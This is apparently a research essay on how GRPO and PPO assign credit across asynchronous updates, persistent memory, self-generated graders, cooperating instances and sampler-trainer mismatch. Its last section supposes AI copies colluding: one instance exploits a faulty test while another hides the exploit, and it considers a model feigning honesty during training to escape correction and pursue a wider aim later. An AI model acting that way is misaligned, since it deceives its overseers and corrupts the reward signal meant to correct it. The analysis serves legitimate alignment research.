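Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others may last hours or days. In an asynchronous system, the longest episodes can span several weight updates. *s³* (2026), a paper on training cooperating models, describes a system that keeps generating text during updates and accepts data up to four updates old.

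Suppose four responses to one prompt are half finished when an update raises each one's chance of success from 25% to 50%. The final scores include the benefit of the update. But the update helped all four responses equally, so it also raised the group average and, on average, doesn't favour any particular opening.

An opening can gain an advantage by suiting the new weights better than other openings do. If the update taught the model to use a calculator, a response whose opening already included a plan to use one will do better than the others. GRPO will then credit that opening for working well with the update, although the plan did not cause the update.

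Standard GRPO can't train on the opening of a response before the response is finished, because it first needs the scores of the whole group. The trainer in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026), for example, takes only completed groups from a queue. Truncated PPO, by contrast, trains on unfinished responses.

The same habit might also appear in responses that finished earlier and shaped the update. An unfinished response still gets no credit for their effect on the update, because responses without the habit benefit just as much from the new weights.

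### Files and memory that outlast a task

An agent can also influence later episodes by leaving files behind. Suppose writing notes for a coding project lowers the success rate on the current task by 5 percentage points but raises it by 20 points on the next. GRPO discourages writing the notes if each task is a separate episode, but favours it if one return covers both tasks, because the net gain is then 15 points.

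Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, used the longer kind of return. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to maintain a memory over a series of conversations, whose length increased from 8 sessions to 32 during training. One call to the model extracts facts, and another inserts, updates or deletes memory entries. After the last session, a separate model answers questions using the memory. The score for a session is the accuracy on questions about facts from that session, minus a penalty if the memory is too long.

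Training rewards effects across the whole series of sessions, even though the sessions look like separate episodes, so a memory entry has to survive all the later sessions to earn full credit. The weights stay fixed until the series ends, so the model gets credit for changing its memory and not for changing its own update.

The formula can also penalize the wrong session within the series. If the model deletes a fact from session 1 during session 3, the resulting wrong answer lowers the score for session 1 but not for session 3.

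Responses are harder to compare when they start from different memories. A response may do badly in session 20 only because it inherited a poor memory from session 19. Yan and colleagues therefore rerun some sessions several times from the same saved memory and compare the results. They score these reruns immediately after the session, so this part of the training doesn't reward entries for surviving later edits.

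The method in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) gives every episode in a series the same final reward, so an early episode that found a crucial fact gets as much credit as one that found nothing useful. The method in *MAGE* rewards each episode for how much it improves on the one before. With no discount between episodes, the earlier scores cancel when the improvements are added up. An action in the first episode then gets credit only for the final score, so the model gets no credit for a first success it can't repeat.

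Some systems keep a memory or skill library throughout training, so an entry can outlast many weight updates. *STRIDE* (2026) observes that one process often revises the memory while another trains the policy, in which case the policy gets no credit for how its later versions use an entry. A few systems do assign such credit. According to *TalentRL* (2026), SkillRise credits changes to a skill library for their usefulness across tasks. The method in *MemQ* (2026) passes credit from later memories back to the ones that helped create them.

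If the system changes the weights between creating an entry and using it, the entry can still receive this kind of credit for the effect of its stored text, as PPO's critic could credit a flag that stayed set. To reward an entry for improving the *weights*, a system would have to measure how training on it changed later performance, as SEAL does.

### Graders shaped by the model

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train on questions without known answers. The code treats the most common of nine sampled answers as correct, and keeps the question if between three and seven of the nine agree. In later training, a response gets a reward of 0.9 for matching the stored answer and 0.1 for using the right format. A language model screens the questions but is told not to solve them, so it can't catch a wrong majority answer.

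The nine answers determine which later responses earn a reward. Training uses new responses, however, so the original answers receive no reward for that effect. If the code instead scored the nine answers against their own majority, each would receive credit for its effect on the vote, but that credit would still come before the update.

If a grader keeps learning during training, GRPO does not account for a response's effect on later grades, just as PPO does not when the reward model is retrained. To keep the reward stable, Yan and colleagues froze the model that answers questions from the memory, which also avoided this problem.

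### Several instances on one task

When several instances of a model work together, each instance's effect on the others may or may not count towards its own reward. Suppose one instance lowers its own score by 0.1 to raise another's by 0.3. If each instance's reward is its own score, training discourages the help. If both receive the average of their scores, the helper's reward rises by 0.1 and training encourages the help.

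The incentive stays within the episode whether or not the instances share weights. In Yan and colleagues' system, the fact extractor and the memory manager are the same model with different prompts. Training rewards both for the quality of the memory they build together, so the extractor can get credit for making the manager's work easier, but both do their work before the update.

Comparing responses within a group can increase the penalty for helping the others. Suppose eight responses to one prompt share a folder, and GRPO compares them with one another. One response writes a note that lowers its own score by 0.05 but raises each of the other seven scores by 0.2. The group average rises by about 0.17, so the writer's score relative to the average falls by about 0.22. Most of the resulting penalty comes from the other responses' gains rather than the writer's own loss.

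### Disagreement between the sampler and the trainer

Language-model training also involves a literal version of the action modifications that Langlois and Everitt studied. Most systems generate responses with one program, the *sampler*, which is built for speed, and calculate gradients with another, the *trainer*. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the two can calculate different probabilities even from identical weights.

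Suppose the trainer gives token A a probability of 0.50, but the sampler gives it 0.40. The trainer adjusts its own distribution, but the executed tokens come from the sampler's, which is *P*<sub>A</sub> in the MAMDP's terms. Nobody samples an intended token from the trainer, so the training code can credit only the executed one. If that token is A, its importance ratio is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25.

If token B is the only other option, its probabilities are 0.50 and 0.60. The table shows the average update for a single-parameter policy, as in the inverted bandit. Positive numbers favour A.

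| Correction | Both tokens earn 1 | Only A earns 1 | Effect of later disagreement on the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.20 | included |
| Ratio for each token | 0 | 0.25 | included |
| Ratio for the whole response | 0 | 0.25 | removed |
| Score centering | 0 | 0.24 | included |

Without a correction, training makes A less likely even though both tokens earn the same reward, an effect Marek and Ryabinin call *drift*. When the average reward is positive, drift pulls the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. Subtracting the group's average reward doesn't remove drift, because the expected reward is still above average after a promising opening and below average after a mistake. Their remedy, *score centering*, subtracts the average gradient under the sampler's probabilities from each token's gradient.

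#### What the corrections do to incentives

A ratio for each token corrects the choice of that token but leaves the sampler's later errors in the return. For example, if rounding errors in the sampler often spoil long calculations, training favours using a calculator, which is a state incentive. Score centering also preserves this incentive. Exact ratios for whole responses would remove it, but they quickly become extreme. GSPO's geometric mean avoids extreme ratios, but its correction is no longer exact.

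None of these methods creates a policy incentive. The sampler runs on a copy of the trainer's weights, so changing the weights could also make the sampler's errors less harmful. The code doesn't reward this effect because it treats the sampler's probabilities as fixed numbers instead of differentiating them.

Lambert reports that the major open-source training libraries cap each token's ratio, typically at 2. Another method, IcePop, drops tokens whose ratios are below 0.5 or above 5. Both would leave the ratio of 1.25 unchanged. PPO's usual limit of 1.2 would remove token A's gradient if its response scored above average, even if the policy had not changed since generating the response. Caps and exclusions reduce noise but restore some of the drift.

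#### Errors that training causes itself

Like Guan and colleagues, Li and colleagues separate the effect of the software from that of weight changes since the response. If the trainer's old weights gave token A a probability of 0.44, the ratio separates into

$$\frac{0.50}{0.40} = \frac{0.50}{0.44} \times \frac{0.44}{0.40} \approx 1.14 \times 1.10$$

The software's part, 1.10, stays roughly constant during training. The other part comes from the trainer's own updates, and its errors can feed into the next update and increase the disagreement.

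*Regularized Score Centering* tested score centering and token ratios by training a small model on number puzzles for 40 steps. Ordinary on-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy, and so did score centering with a low-precision sampler. When the sampler kept its initial weights throughout, accuracy was 12.2% with score centering, 20.9% with token ratios and 32.0% with both. The paper also found that score centering can get worse as the sampler becomes more out of date.

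Score centering helped most when the sampler's numerical errors were severe. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a sampler they deliberately made very imprecise. The model reached 30% accuracy on its training problems with score centering and 12% with capped token ratios. It ended below 5% with every other method. A milder loss of precision caused no instability, even without a correction.

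In these experiments, the policy influenced its own updates through the data it generated and through the sampler's copy of its weights, but training did not reward that influence. Drift can change the weights even when every response earns the same reward, so the policy gains no reward from drift.

### Models that already want reward beyond the episode

The score GRPO gives a response doesn't depend on why the model gave that response. The correct response in the group of four gets +0.75 whether the model wanted to solve the problem, earn a reward or keep training from changing some other goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the patterns of thought that led to it, but doesn't necessarily make a model value reward. In one example, a system rewarded for putting away rubbish learns to care about putting away rubbish.

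A model could still come to value reward, perhaps including reward in other episodes. The text it learned from may describe all copies of an AI as one individual, so it might want every copy to earn reward. This motive could lower an instance's own reward when episodes affect each other. Suppose one instance earns 1 point by exploiting a faulty test, and a second earns 0.5 in a separate episode for reporting honestly whether that happened. If the second reports the exploit, the first loses its point. If the second cares about both rewards, it will hide the exploit and lose its own 0.5. Training would then discourage hiding the exploit and might also weaken the desire for every copy to earn reward.

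If episodes never affect one another, this conflict doesn't arise, and the motive could survive because training never tests it.

The main objection is that the model may hide the motive. If it understands how training works, it could report honestly for now to avoid being changed, and pursue its wider aim later. Its responses would earn the same scores as those of a model that cared only about the current episode, so GRPO could not distinguish the two. But the model would have to recognise reliably when to report honestly, and each mistake would lower its reward. The two motives are also similar, so a small change to the weights might turn the wider motive into the narrower one before the model learned to hide it.

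The argument from contact also depends on how developers assign the rewards. If both instances received the sum of their rewards, hiding the exploit would raise that sum by 0.5, and GRPO would reinforce it.
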